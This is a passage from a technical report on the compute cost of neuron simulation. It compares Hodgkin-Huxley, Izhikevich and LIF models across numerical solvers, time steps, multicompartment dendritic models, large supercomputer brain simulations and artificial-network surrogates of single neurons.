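Equations are stiff when a fast process forces the solver to take short steps even though the quantities of interest change slowly. The HH equations become stiff during a spike. With all the channel conductances added together, the voltage equation has the form

dV/dt = −(G/C) × (V − V_eq)

where G is the total conductance, C the capacitance and V_eq the voltage towards which the open channels currently pull the cell. A forward Euler step of length h multiplies the distance from V_eq by 1 − h × G/C. If h × G/C exceeds 2, this factor is below −1, so the voltage overshoots V_eq and ends up further away on the other side. The next step makes matters worse.

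Near the peak of a spike, m is around 0.9, h around 0.4 and n around 0.5. With the standard conductances, G/C is then about 37.5 per millisecond, nearly all of it from the sodium channels. The longest stable Euler step is therefore 2/37.5, or about 0.05 ms. With a step of 0.01 ms, the factor is 0.63 and the voltage settles smoothly. If the step is 0.1 ms, the factor is −2.75 and the voltage swings further from V_eq at each step while the channels stay open.

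At the 0.1 ms step that Izhikevich assumed for the HH model, the gates stay within their possible range but the voltage does not. Published tests are consistent with this calculation. Valadez-Godínez and colleagues give forward Euler and RK4 results for the HH model only at steps of 0.01 ms or less. In Tian and Zhou's network, RK2 worked at 0.02 ms and failed at 0.05 ms. With forward Euler and 0.01 ms steps, the HH neuron takes 118 × 100 = 11,800 FLOPs per simulated millisecond, ten times the usual figure.

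Runge-Kutta methods do little for stability. RK2 has the same step-size limit as forward Euler. RK4 allows steps only about 40 per cent longer and takes about 490 operations per step.

Exponential Euler instead treats G and V_eq as constant during the step and applies the exact solution for that case, which multiplies the distance from V_eq by exp(−h × G/C). This factor is always between 0 and 1, so the voltage cannot overshoot. The gate equations have the same form, so the same method works for them. It adds one exponential for each of the four variables, for a total of 59 ordinary operations and ten exponentials per step, or 159 operations if an exponential counts as ten.

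A stable solution can still be wrong. In the 2017 tests, the HH model should have produced eight spikes in 100 ms. Exponential Euler produced seven with 0.1 ms steps, most of them at the wrong times, and five with 1 ms steps.

Tian and Zhou tested second-order methods on a network of 100 HH neurons for ten seconds of simulated time. They found that a purely exponential method is less accurate than RK2 between spikes. The exponential method splits the voltage equation into two parts and approximates one of them. Between spikes, both parts are large and nearly cancel, so a small error in one is large relative to their sum. Tian and Zhou's method therefore uses the exponential formula only for the 3.5 ms after a neuron's voltage crosses −50 mV and RK2 the rest of the time. The table gives the error in the mean firing rate.

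| Step (ms) | RK2 | Exponential | Switching method | Computing time, switching method (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30.6 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.07% | 0 | 15.3 |
| 0.05 | no result | 0.7% | 0.07% | 6.2 |
| 0.1 | no result | 2.7% | 0.07% | 3.1 |
| 0.2 | no result | 10% | 0.15% | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | no result | 42% | no result | – |
| 1 | no result | 87% | no result | – |

An RK2 step for the HH model takes about 240 operations. The switching method uses RK2 most of the time and runs about as fast at the same step size, so with 0.2 ms steps it needs roughly 240 × 5 = 1,200 FLOPs per simulated millisecond. This matches Izhikevich's figure but uses a better solver. The figure is defensible for the HH model if a 0.15 per cent error in the firing rate is acceptable, but forward Euler will need several times more operations.

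Another way to avoid the stiffness is to change the model. Griffin, Jungpaibul and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing Fast Time Scales of the Hodgkin-Huxley Neuron Model*, added a reset to the HH model. When the voltage exceeds −35 mV, the program records a spike, sets the voltage to −77 mV and sets the gates to fixed, hand-tuned values. Outside the spike itself, the voltage closely followed the original model for every input they tried, and its steepest slope was 3.3 to 3.5 times lower. This suggests that longer steps would work, although the researchers did not measure running time. A more common shortcut, which sets the fast sodium gate m directly to its steady value for the current voltage, made the slope ten times steeper and produced false spikes.

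### The upstroke and reset of the Izhikevich model

The Izhikevich model has no sodium channels, but its voltage rises even faster than the HH model's. In tests by Griffin and colleagues, its steepest slope was about 10 per cent greater. The squared term makes the voltage accelerate until the program cuts it off at 30 mV, so small differences in the time step lead to large differences near the peak.

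If v starts at −40 mV, the recovery variable u stays at −10 and the input is 10, the exact solution reaches 30 mV after 0.78 ms. Forward Euler with 1 ms steps goes from −40 to −16 mV and then to 74 mV, so the program records the spike after 2 ms, which is 1.22 ms late. With 0.1 ms steps, it records the spike after 1.0 ms, still 0.22 ms late.

The reset then returns v to a fixed value, which removes the overshoot. But it only adds a constant to u, so any error in u remains and affects the timing of later spikes. Valadez-Godínez and colleagues ran all three models using forward Euler with a 0.05 ms step and a firing rate of 70 spikes per second. By the end of one second, the Izhikevich neuron's spike timing was off by about one interval between spikes, or 14 ms. The HH neuron's error was negligible because its model has no reset.

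The safe time step also depends on the input. Heidarpur found that the Euler step at which the Izhikevich neuron becomes unstable varies exponentially with the input current, so a step that works at one level of activity may fail at another.

These errors can change a whole network's behaviour. *Critical synchronization and 1/f noise in inhibitory/excitatory rich-club neural networks* describes a reproducibility study by Pauli and colleagues in which the dynamics of an Izhikevich network changed as they shortened the step from 1 to 0.1 ms. They had to adjust the synaptic strengths to get similar activity at the shorter step.

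### The models at equal accuracy

Skocik and Long found the time step that the LIF, Izhikevich and HH models each needed for an accurate solution, then counted the operations at that step. They solved each model with forward Euler, RK4 and exponential Euler, and stored the HH rates in lookup tables. According to Valadez-Godínez and colleagues, Skocik and Long simulated one second with constant currents that produced regular firing at about 70, 90 and 120 spikes per second. They measured error against an RK4 solution with steps of 0.0001 ms, both in the voltage over a single spike and in the firing frequency, which they calculated from the times of the second and last spikes. The LIF model needed the fewest operations, and the HH and Izhikevich models needed similar numbers, whereas Izhikevich's comparison had found a 92-fold gap between those two.

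The frequency measure is weak because a simulation can produce the right number of spikes at the wrong times. Valadez-Godínez and colleagues kept the models, solvers and currents in their 2017 study but compared whole spike trains. Their score is 1 when every spike comes within 2 ms of a spike in the reference simulation and 0 when the matches are no better than chance. The table below lists their scores for 100 ms of firing at about 70 spikes per second, alongside operation counts made by hand that treat each exponential as ten operations. Each model is compared with its own RK4 solution at a time step of 0.0001 ms, which has 11 spikes for the Izhikevich model and 8 for the HH model.

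| Model and solver | Step (ms) | FLOPs per step | FLOPs per simulated ms | Spikes | Timing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, forward Euler | 1 | 13 | 13 | 9 | 0.32 |
| | 0.1 | 13 | 130 | 11 | 0.19 |
| | 0.01 | 13 | 1,300 | 11 | 1.00 |
| Izhikevich, RK4 | 1 | 65 | 65 | 4 | 0.20 |
| | 0.1 | 65 | 650 | 11 | 1.00 |
| | 0.01 | 65 | 6,500 | 11 | 1.00 |
| HH, forward Euler | 1 | 118 | unstable | – | – |
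| | 0.1 | 118 | unstable | – | – |
| | 0.01 | 118 | 11,800 | 8 | 1.00 |
| HH, exponential Euler | 1 | 159 | 159 | 5 | −0.31 |
| | 0.1 | 159 | 1,590 | 7 | 0.14 |
| | 0.01 | 159 | 15,900 | 8 | 1.00 |

At the usual 13 FLOPs per millisecond, the Izhikevich model misses two of 11 spikes and has poor spike timing. Forward Euler with a 0.1 ms step produces the right number of spikes, but the timing score is only 0.19. Measuring only spike frequency would not reveal this error.

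Among the settings in the table that get every spike right, the lowest compute is 650 FLOPs per millisecond for the Izhikevich model and 11,800 for the HH model, a ratio of 18. The ratio is smaller if the whole voltage trace has to be accurate. Valadez-Godínez and colleagues also scored the trace from 0 to 1. The Izhikevich model with RK4 scored 0.86 at a time step of 0.1 ms and 0.99 at 0.01 ms, while the HH model with forward Euler scored 0.999 at 0.01 ms. With a 0.01 ms step for both, the Izhikevich model takes 6,500 FLOPs per millisecond and the ratio falls to 1.8.

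They chose these last settings as the best compromise for the two models, and measured computing times 24 to 40 per cent longer for the HH model. This gap is even smaller than the gap in operation counts, probably because they wrote their programs in Python, which spends much of its time on work other than arithmetic. With the same solver and step, the HH model took only 3.6 times as long as the Izhikevich model, although it needs nine times as many operations.

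Valadez-Godínez, Sossa and Santiago-Montero (2020), in *On the accuracy and computational cost of spiking neuron implementation*, went further and ranked the HH model without lookup tables as the most accurate and efficient, and as needing the least computation. They ranked the Izhikevich model as the least efficient and as needing the most computation. They used the same three solvers and added randomly varying currents, which increased both the error and the computing time. In the programs that Valadez-Godínez and colleagues (2019) published as supplementary material, the steps again ranged from 0.0001 to 1 ms, and the measures included spike timing, the voltage trace, the displacement of the last spike and the firing frequency.

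"Inexpensive" here refers to a relative score, which divides a simulation's computing time by the time the same model needs with RK4 at 0.0001 ms. A model whose reference simulation is very slow can therefore score well and still take longer than the others. This happened in 2017, when the HH model had the best overall score, at 0.872 against 0.866 for the Izhikevich model, and also the longest computing time. The 2020 ranking uses the same kind of score, so it is good evidence that the HH model tolerates solvers that need little computation, but weak evidence that an HH neuron takes less computation than an Izhikevich neuron.

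### What Izhikevich's comparison still gets right

Izhikevich's ranking of the models by computational cost is correct for a single step. In the 2017 tests, which used forward Euler with a 0.01 ms time step, the LIF model took the least time, followed by the Izhikevich model and then the HH model.

The HH model also still takes far more computation than the LIF model. An LIF neuron with 0.1 ms steps takes 50 FLOPs per millisecond and got every spike right in the 100 ms test. The HH model with forward Euler takes 11,800, or 236 times as many. The ratio was 240 in the original comparison, and it barely changes because both models need steps about ten times shorter than Izhikevich assumed. With the switching method, the HH model takes 1,200 FLOPs per millisecond, and the ratio drops to 24.

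Izhikevich's claim that his model needs about as little computation as the LIF model does not hold up. His model takes 650 FLOPs per millisecond, 13 times as many as the LIF model, whereas the original figures give a ratio of 2.6. A user who needs only the general firing pattern can still use 1 ms steps at 13 FLOPs each, as Izhikevich did. The later studies tested only regular firing, so they don't affect his findings on which patterns each model can produce.

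### Lookup tables and adaptive steps

Lookup tables for the HH rates reduce the count from 118 to 38 operations per step, but the measured savings in computing time are smaller, and the tables do not improve numerical stability. In the 2017 tests, with forward Euler at 0.01 ms and rates stored at intervals of 1 mV, the tables shortened the computing time by about a quarter and made the spike times slightly less accurate. Valadez-Godínez and colleagues recommended the tables then, but in 2020 they found that the version with tables was slower and less accurate than the one without.

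An adaptive solver changes the time step during the run to keep the estimated error at each step below a set limit. It takes long steps while the neuron is quiet and short ones during a spike. *NeuroML-DB*, which describes a database of neuron models, reports step counts for the adaptive solver in NEURON, a widely used simulator. Across many cell models, the number of steps per simulated second was roughly a baseline plus a fixed number for each spike. The neuron term in a compute estimate therefore depends on the firing rate with an adaptive solver, but not with fixed steps.

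The savings shrink in a network if all the neurons share one step. With 10,000 HH neurons that each fire once per second and need short steps for 3.5 ms per spike, about 35 are spiking at any moment, so the shared step never gets long. Giving each neuron its own step avoids this, but the program has to coordinate neurons that are at different points in simulated time. Tian and Zhou's method keeps one step for the whole network and changes only the formula for each neuron.

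Implicit solvers also remain stable at long steps. They calculate the rate of change from the state at the end of the step, which is still unknown, so they have to solve an equation at every step to find that state. Griffin and colleagues point out that implicit solvers guarantee stability but not accuracy.

Short steps also make it harder to run a simulation quickly, which a FLOP count does not show. More processors can share the neurons, but each step has to wait for the previous one. A real-time simulation with 0.01 ms steps has only 10 microseconds for each step, including the time the processors take to exchange spikes.

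### Numerical precision

Most scientific programs use double precision, which stores each number in 64 bits. Shorter or simpler number formats need less memory and energy. According to figures cited in *Stochastic rounding and reduced-precision fixed-point arithmetic for solving neural ordinary differential equations* (Hopkins, Mikaitis and colleagues, 2020), a 32-bit integer adder uses a ninth of the energy and a thirtieth of the chip area of a 32-bit floating-point adder. The study used SpiNNaker, a computer for simulating spiking networks. Its processors have only integer arithmetic, so its programs store most quantities as fixed-point numbers, which are integers with an agreed position for the binary point. In the usual format, neighbouring values are about 0.00003 apart.

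Even small rounding errors can matter in this format. The standard compiler rounded the constant 0.04 in the Izhikevich model down to 0.03998, which at −65 mV changes the voltage's rate of change by about 0.09 mV per millisecond. In *Rigorous Neural Network Simulations*, Trensch, Gutzen and colleagues (2018) compared a network of 1,000 Izhikevich neurons on SpiNNaker with the original program and found that even small deviations in single neurons affected the network's activity.

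Hopkins and colleagues reduced the rounding errors by rounding up or down at random. The probability of rounding up equals the discarded remainder divided by the gap between adjacent representable numbers, so the errors tend to cancel instead of accumulating. With this method, 32-bit fixed-point arithmetic gave more accurate spike times than 32-bit floating-point for a range of firing patterns and solvers, and six random bits per rounding were enough.

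Low precision works badly with very short steps, because the change in each step comes close to the spacing between representable numbers. If b × v − u is 1 and a is 0.02, the recovery variable u changes by 0.0002 in a step of 0.01 ms. That is six or seven times the spacing, so rounding to the nearest value can alter the change by up to 8 per cent. Hopkins and colleagues therefore prefer a second-order solver with longer steps, and estimate that a rival scheme using forward Euler with short steps needs about ten times as many operations.

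## Costing models with dendrites and many compartments

The voltage far out on a dendrite can differ by tens of millivolts from the voltage at the soma. Multicompartment models capture such differences by dividing the cell into pieces, each with its own voltage and equations like those of the HH model. The computation they require grows with the number of pieces and with the number of channels and synapses on them. Current flows between the pieces, so the program has to solve for all the voltages together.

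### Cutting a cell into compartments

A dendrite behaves like a leaky electrical cable, with current flowing along the inside and escaping through the membrane. The cable equation describes the resulting voltage at every point. A computer can only handle a limited number of points, so NEURON treats a cell as a tree of unbranched cables called sections and divides each section into compartments, as *CoreNEURON* explains. The voltage is the same throughout each compartment.

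The equation for compartment i, in the general form given in *Simplified two-compartment neuron with calcium dynamics*, is:

C_i × dV_i/dt = I_i + sum over neighbours j of g_ij × (V_j − V_i)

C_i is the compartment's capacitance and I_i is the current that enters through its own leak, channels and synapses. The sum adds the current from each neighbouring compartment, which is proportional to the difference in voltage between the two compartments. Without the sum, this would be a single-compartment model. The coupling conductance g_ij is larger when dendrites are thicker and compartments are shorter.

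The modeller chooses the number of compartments, often by comparing compartment length with the length constant, the distance over which a steady voltage in a long dendrite falls to about 37 per cent of its starting value. Amsalem, Eyal and colleagues (2020), in *An efficient analytical reduction of detailed nonlinear neuron models*, found that making compartments shorter than a tenth of a length constant did not improve spike timing in a simplified cell. Their detailed model of a large pyramidal cell from rat cortex has 642 compartments.

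### Hines's method for solving the tree

Forward Euler needs very short time steps to solve the cable equation because current moves quickly between neighbouring compartments. Consider a dendrite 1 µm thick, divided into 20 µm compartments, with an internal resistivity of 100 Ω cm and a membrane capacitance of 1 µF/cm². The coupling conductance divided by the capacitance is about 62 per millisecond, so forward Euler becomes unstable at steps longer than about 0.008 ms. Halving the compartment length reduces this limit to a quarter, so the simulation would need twice as many compartments and four times as many steps, or eight times the computation.

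Detailed simulators therefore use implicit solvers, which remain stable at longer steps. *Jaxley* (Deistler, Kadhim and colleagues, 2025) used one with steps of 0.025 ms, or 40 per millisecond. Each step is harder to compute, because each compartment's new voltage depends on its neighbours' new voltages, which are also unknown. Programs usually hold the channel conductances fixed while they solve for the voltages, so a cell with 1,000 compartments gives 1,000 linear equations with 1,000 unknowns. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for such a system, takes about two thirds of the cube of the number of unknowns, or 670 million operations per step.

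In 1984 Michael Hines, who developed NEURON, published a method that needs only a few thousand operations. It works because a neuron's branches never rejoin. Every compartment except the soma has exactly one neighbour on the path to the soma, so the equation for the tip of a dendrite contains only two unknowns, the tip's voltage and that neighbour's. The program expresses the tip's voltage in terms of the neighbour's and substitutes the result into the neighbour's equation, which leaves the neighbour as the new tip.

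Suppose two dendritic compartments, A and B, meet at the soma S, and input arrives at A. With voltages in millivolts above rest, the equations for one step might be:

3A − S = 12

3B − S = 0

4S − A − B = 0

The dendritic equations give A = 4 + S/3 and B = S/3. Substituting these into the soma's equation leaves S as the only unknown, and solving gives S = 1.2 mV. Putting this value back into the dendritic equations gives A = 4.4 mV and B = 0.4 mV.

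Eliminating a compartment on the pass toward the soma takes five operations, and finding its voltage on the pass back out takes three. The total is about 8 operations per compartment however the tree branches, or about 8,000 per step for 1,000 compartments. This count depends on eliminating the dendrites before the soma. Eliminating the soma first would link A and B directly, and in a heavily branched cell such links would soon add many extra terms to the equations.

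### Adding up the operations

The number of operations for one cell follows from its parts:

FLOPs per simulated ms = steps per ms × (compartments × FLOPs per compartment + synapses × FLOPs per synapse)

For example, a cell with 1,000 compartments, each with the sodium, potassium and leak currents of the HH model, would take 4.8 million FLOPs per simulated millisecond at 120 FLOPs per compartment per step and 40 steps per millisecond. Hines's method would add 0.3 million, or about 7 per cent.

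In a common model, the conductance of a synapse rises and falls as the difference between two decaying exponentials. Updating the conductance takes two multiplications and a subtraction, and including it in the compartment's voltage equation takes three more operations. If the program updates each synapse separately at every step, adding 10,000 synapses takes another 2.4 million FLOPs per millisecond, half as many as the compartments take.

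Many excitatory synapses also have NMDA receptors, whose conductance is calculated from the voltage using an exponential. If an exponential counts as ten operations, a synapse with these receptors takes about 27 operations per step instead of 6. Amsalem and colleagues gave their pyramidal cell 8,000 excitatory synapses with NMDA receptors and 2,000 inhibitory synapses without them. By this count, the synapses take 9.1 million FLOPs per millisecond, nearly twice as many as the compartments.

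The table shows how far the contents of the compartments and synapses change the result. Its compartment figures include the tree solve.

| Part of the illustrative cell | FLOPs per step, each | FLOPs per simulated ms |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 compartments with only a leak | 10 | 0.4 million |
| 1,000 compartments with HH channels | 128 | 5.1 million |
| 1,000 compartments with nine channel types, two gates each | about 650 | 26 million |
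| 10,000 simple synapses | 6 | 2.4 million |
| 10,000 synapses, 8,000 with NMDA receptors | 23 on average | 9.1 million |

The number of compartments alone is therefore a poor guide to the cost. A cell with channels only near the soma takes about a twelfth of the computation of a cell of the same shape with HH channels throughout. Published models fall between these extremes. Deistler and colleagues, for example, used nine channel types in a pyramidal cell but spread them over its dendrites, soma and axon.

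The synapse figures are easier to reduce. As in a point neuron, synapses that decay at the same rates can share one set of variables if they are in the same compartment. With one excitatory and one inhibitory type per compartment, the simple synapses would take 12,000 operations per step instead of 60,000.

With HH channels and simple synapses, the illustrative cell takes about 7.5 million FLOPs per simulated millisecond, or 7.5 billion FLOP/s in real time. This is about 6,000 times as much computation as an HH point neuron takes.

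An independent count gives a similar number. Cremonesi and Schürmann, in *Understanding Computational Costs of Cellular-Level Brain Tissue Simulations Through Analytical Performance Models*, counted 8.5 billion operations per simulated second, or 8.5 million per millisecond, for an average cell in a detailed model of rat cortex. The close match is partly luck, because cells in that model have many more types of channel than the HH model, spread unevenly over their dendrites. Still, it suggests that several million operations per millisecond is the right order of magnitude for a cell with a full dendritic tree.

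### The Blue Brain reconstruction

The model that Cremonesi and Schürmann counted comes from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate brain tissue in detail. In 2015 Henry Markram and colleagues published the project's reconstruction of a small piece of rat cortex, with dendritic trees based on real cells. Amsalem and colleagues report that simulating 30 seconds of activity in a network of 200,000 such neurons took several hours on a Blue Gene/Q supercomputer. An hour is 120 times as long as 30 seconds, so the simulation ran several hundred times slower than real time.

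At 8.5 billion operations per neuron per simulated second, simulating the 30 seconds required about 5 × 10¹⁶ operations. If the run took four hours, the computer performed about 3.5 trillion useful operations per second. Cremonesi and Schürmann also predicted that the running time of this model would hardly change with the firing rate, because the program updates every synapse and every channel at every step.

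### The mouse cortex on Fugaku

A much larger simulation followed in November 2025, when a Japanese and American team presented a model of the whole mouse cortex. They ran it on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer with 158,976 single-processor nodes. According to *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025), a press release from the University of Electro-Communications, one of the institutions involved, the model has almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected brain regions. The paper's title gives nine million neurons. Anton Arkhipov, a project leader at the Allen Institute, told GeekWire that each neuron has hundreds of compartments and that one second of activity took at most 32 seconds to simulate.

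Most of those compartments probably contain little besides a leak current. The team used what the Allen Institute calls perisomatic models, which have realistic dendrites but place the main ion channels around the soma, according to the *Specifications and Limitations* of Neulite, the simulator they wrote for the project. Neulite replaces each cell's real axon with a short artificial one and supports only the double-exponential synapse described above.

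The parts of the cost formula give a rough estimate of 0.8 million FLOPs per simulated millisecond for such a cell, with more than four fifths going to synapses. This assumes 300 compartments with only a leak, nine channel types at the soma, steps of 0.025 ms, and about 2,900 synapses per neuron, the average implied by the 26 billion synapses. Even with HH channels in all 300 compartments, the estimate would be only 2.2 million.

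Multiplying a computer's peak speed by the running time can greatly overstate how much computation a simulation took. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cortex run used 145,728 nodes and achieved an estimated 7.31 petaflop/s, or 7.31 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Each node has a peak speed of 3.072 × 10¹² FLOP/s in double precision, according to *The First Star-by-star N-body/Hydrodynamics Simulation of Our Galaxy* (2025), which also used Fugaku. The nodes' combined peak is therefore about 448 petaflop/s, and the reported performance is 1.6 per cent of that.

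| Basis of the calculation | FLOPs per simulated second, whole cortex | FLOPs per neuron per simulated ms |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed for 32 seconds | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 1.6 billion |
| 7.31 petaflop/s for 32 seconds | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ | 26 million |
| Hand count for the assumed cell | 8 × 10¹⁵ | 0.8 million |

The peak speed overstates the hand count by a factor of nearly 2,000. The choice of peak figure makes little difference by comparison, since *Scaling Neural-Network-Based Molecular Dynamics with Long-Range Electrostatic Interactions* (2025) gives 537 petaflop/s for the whole of Fugaku, and multiplying the per-node figure by the number of nodes gives 488.

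The 30-fold gap between the lower two rows is harder to explain. Neulite may perform many operations that the hand count leaves out, and the team may have used shorter time steps. More likely, the 7.31 petaflop/s and the 32 seconds come from different runs, and the benchmark that reached 7.31 petaflop/s gave each processor more work. The middle row is therefore best read as an upper limit.

### Why so much of the machine is idle

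The cortex model gave each processor very little work. Each Fugaku node has 48 cores, so nine million neurons on 145,728 nodes come to about 1.3 neurons per core. At 0.8 million FLOPs per millisecond, a core at peak speed would finish one simulated second in less than 0.02 seconds, but the actual run took up to 32 seconds.

Some of the remaining time goes to fetching data. Cremonesi and Schürmann estimate that simulating one Blue Brain neuron for one second moves about 31 gigabytes between memory and processor. On the 18-core server processor they studied, memory traffic accounted for about 60 per cent of the Blue Brain model's running time, even with an efficient program.

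At every exchange of spikes, cores must also wait for the slowest one to finish. With only one or two neurons per core, a single large neuron can delay the whole machine. Cremonesi and Schürmann found that as a simulation spreads over more processors, its main limit eventually becomes the delay in starting each exchange rather than the amount of data sent.

Reaching peak speed also requires that the vector units, which apply one operation to many numbers at once, are always full. Neulite's *Publication* lists the use of Fugaku's vector instructions among the project's technical contributions. But some vector capacity goes unused because neighbouring compartments may contain different channels, and Hines's method has to process the compartments of a branch in order.

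For the same reasons, a 32-fold slowdown does not mean that a computer 32 times as powerful would run the model in real time, since adding nodes would leave even less work for each one. A larger model would use the same machine more efficiently. Arkhipov told GeekWire that a macaque brain with 6 billion neurons could fit on Fugaku, which would put about 38,000 neurons on each node. Each node has 32 gigabytes of memory, or about 0.85 megabytes per neuron, less than a third of the 2.9 megabytes that Cremonesi and Schürmann count for a Blue Brain neuron. The macaque model would also take far longer than 32 seconds to run each simulated second.

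Arkhipov stressed that the run demonstrated technical feasibility and that the model is neither complete nor necessarily accurate. It has no plasticity, the process by which synapses change with experience, and no neuromodulators, the chemicals that alter the behaviour of whole groups of neurons. According to Neulite's documentation, neurons can receive only a constant current from outside the network, and the program sets the exact position of each synapse at random. Adding the missing mechanisms would require more operations, but nobody knows how many.

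### Reducing the dendritic tree

The surest way to lower the operation count is to use fewer compartments. Neuron_Reduce, a method by Amsalem and colleagues, replaces each dendrite that leaves the soma, including all its branches, with one unbranched cylinder that has the same membrane properties. The method calculates the cylinder's length and diameter so that a steady current has the same effect on the soma as it did in the original dendrite, whether the current enters at the base or at the electrically most distant tip.

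The method then moves each synapse to the point on the cylinder where it affects the soma as strongly as it did in the full tree. Synapses that land at the same point share one set of variables but keep their own activation times. The method moves ion channels the same way, so a dendritic region that produces calcium spikes in the full model still does in the reduced one.

For the pyramidal cell, Neuron_Reduce cut the number of compartments from 642 to 50. With 10,000 synapses, simulating 50 seconds of activity took 2,906 seconds for the full model and 68.7 seconds for the reduced one. This is a 42-fold speed-up, although the number of compartments fell only 13-fold. Much of the extra speed-up comes from merging synapses. A hand count with HH channels and simple synapses gives 5.7 million FLOPs per millisecond for the full model and about 0.3 million for the reduced one, a factor of 20.

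Amsalem and colleagues report that reduced models run 40 to 250 times faster than full models for cells with 10,000 to 100,000 synapses, but the largest speed-ups come partly from memory use rather than savings in arithmetic. Above about 75,000 synapses, the full model no longer fits in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory, and slows down disproportionately, while the reduced model avoids this slowdown. The lower end of the range is therefore better for estimating savings in FLOPs.

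The loss of accuracy depends on the input. The full pyramidal cell model fired 11.8 times per second and the reduced one 11.3. Their spike trains scored 0.8 on a measure that is 0 when no spikes coincide and 1 when all do. Across 88 other cortical models, average scores by cell type ranged from 0.43 to 0.86. With NMDA receptors, the match was poor when the cell fired slowly and improved above about seven spikes per second. This is a serious limitation for brain estimates, which usually assume average firing rates well below that.

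The problem with NMDA receptors comes from merging branches. In the full cell, a cluster of inputs can raise the voltage of one branch enough to increase its own NMDA current, while neighbouring branches stay quiet. The reduced model gives all these branches a single voltage, close to their average. In one test, Amsalem and colleagues activated 12 synapses along a branch in different orders. The reduced model's response at the soma was on average 1.7 mV too large without NMDA receptors and 4.8 mV too large with them, although it distinguished the orders about as well as the full cell.

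Later methods let the modeller keep more of the dendritic tree. *Data-driven reduction of dendritic morphologies with preserved dendro-somatic responses* (Wybo, Jordan and colleagues, 2021) fits a reduced model with any chosen number of compartments to the responses of the full model. Reduced models with only a few compartments reproduced calcium spikes, NMDA spikes and spikes that travel back into the dendrites. Removing whole branches worked only if the conductance of the synapses moved from them did not fluctuate too much. *DendroTweaks, an interactive approach for unraveling dendritic dynamics* extends Neuron_Reduce so that it can simplify parts of a dendrite and leave the rest intact.

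Removing the dendritic tree saves the most computation. Christian Rössert and colleagues converted the Blue Brain circuit into point neurons with similar responses, while keeping synapses whose conductance changes over time. Cremonesi and Schürmann count 17,000 FLOPs per millisecond for this version, 500 times fewer than for the original. The point-neuron version loses any processing that depends on separate voltages in the dendrites.

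### Faster simulators for the same equations

Programs for graphics processors (GPUs) shorten the running time by performing many operations at once. The total number of operations stays roughly the same, so these speed-ups should not reduce the neuron term of a compute estimate.

*A GPU-based computational framework that bridges neuron simulation and artificial intelligence* presents a way to spread Hines's method across a GPU's many cores. As elimination proceeds from the branch tips inward, compartments on separate branches do not depend on each other, so the program can eliminate them at the same time. This is exactly as precise as using the original order. For large numbers of complex cells, the new method was 15 times as fast as an existing GPU method and up to 1,500 times as fast as the serial method on a conventional processor.

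The shape of the cell limits how much vector units can speed up the solution. *A NEST-based framework unlocks massively parallel simulation of networks of multi-compartment neurons* tests two artificial extremes, a cell with one compartment on each of many branches and a cell with all its compartments on a single branch. Vector units speed up the solution of the branched cell, but the compartments of the unbranched cell have to be solved one after another. Both cells need about 8 operations per compartment.

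Speed-ups on GPUs also depend heavily on the baseline. The factor of 1,500 comes from comparing thousands of GPU threads with a serial program. Cremonesi and Schürmann predicted that a GPU would run the Blue Brain model only seven to nine times as fast as their 18-core server processor.

For large cells or many simulations at once, Deistler and colleagues' simulator Jaxley ran about 100 times as fast on a GPU as NEURON did on a CPU. Its results matched NEURON's to within a millivolt in voltage and a millisecond in timing. Jaxley was about as fast as NEURON or faster when both ran on a CPU, so most of the gain came from the GPU.

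Deistler and colleagues also simulated 2,000 detailed neurons with HH channels and a million synapses on a single A100, a GPU common in AI research. Simulating 0.2 seconds took 21 seconds, 105 times slower than real time. The network had 3.92 million variables. If each synapse has one variable and each compartment has four, each neuron has about 365 compartments on average and takes 1.9 million FLOPs per simulated millisecond. On these assumptions, the GPU performed about 36 billion useful operations per second, a tiny fraction of its peak speed.

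Jaxley can also calculate how a small change in each of a network's parameters would affect its output, which lets researchers train detailed neurons in the same way as artificial neural networks. For the same network, with 3.2 million parameters, this calculation took 144 seconds, about seven times as long as the simulation. In other tests it took between 3 and 20 times as long. Estimates of training compute therefore have to include this calculation for every training step, but it isn't needed to run a trained network.

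## Costing an artificial network that imitates a detailed neuron

Researchers can reproduce a detailed model's output without solving its equations every time. They run the model, record its input spikes and its response, and train an artificial neural network to predict the response from the spikes. The trained network, called a surrogate, then replaces the model. Its operations are easy to count because nearly all of them are multiplications and additions.

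An artificial neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the network's predictions match the recorded output.

Early networks built to imitate a neuron predicted only its average firing rate. According to *Dendrites and Efficiency*, Poirazi and Mel found in 2003 that imitating a pyramidal neuron required at least two layers, one for its nonlinear dendrites and one for the threshold at the soma. Carlsmith reports that a two-layer network explained 94 per cent of the variance in the response, compared with 82 per cent for a one-layer network.

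### A seven-layer network for one pyramidal cell

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, set the harder target of predicting individual spikes to the millisecond. They imitated a multicompartment model of a rat's layer 5 pyramidal cell, one of the large neurons in the deeper part of the cortex. The model has 639 compartments and 12 types of ion channel in its dendrites, and it can produce calcium spikes. Each compartment received one excitatory and one inhibitory input, making 1,278 inputs in total. *Scalable Dendritic Modeling Advances Expressive and Robust Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (2024), which uses the same data, places 377 of the 639 input sites on the apical dendrite, which rises towards the surface of the cortex.

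The input spikes were random, and their rates also varied randomly over time. Beniaguev and colleagues compare the total input to that of 8,000 excitatory synapses receiving one spike per second each and 2,000 inhibitory synapses receiving four each, or 16 spikes per millisecond. The simulated cell fired about once per second.

The surrogate was a temporal convolutional network. Each unit takes input from a short stretch of recent activity in the layer below, so adding layers lengthens the window of past input the network can use. The network has no memory beyond this window. Every millisecond, it predicts the voltage at the soma and the probability of a spike.

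Beniaguev and colleagues got a good fit with seven layers of 128 units each. The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives the required depth as five to eight layers. The predicted voltage had a root-mean-square error of 0.71 mV and explained 94.6 per cent of the variance. For spikes, the network had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.9911. This is the probability that the network gives a higher spike probability to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to one without. Guessing would score 0.5.

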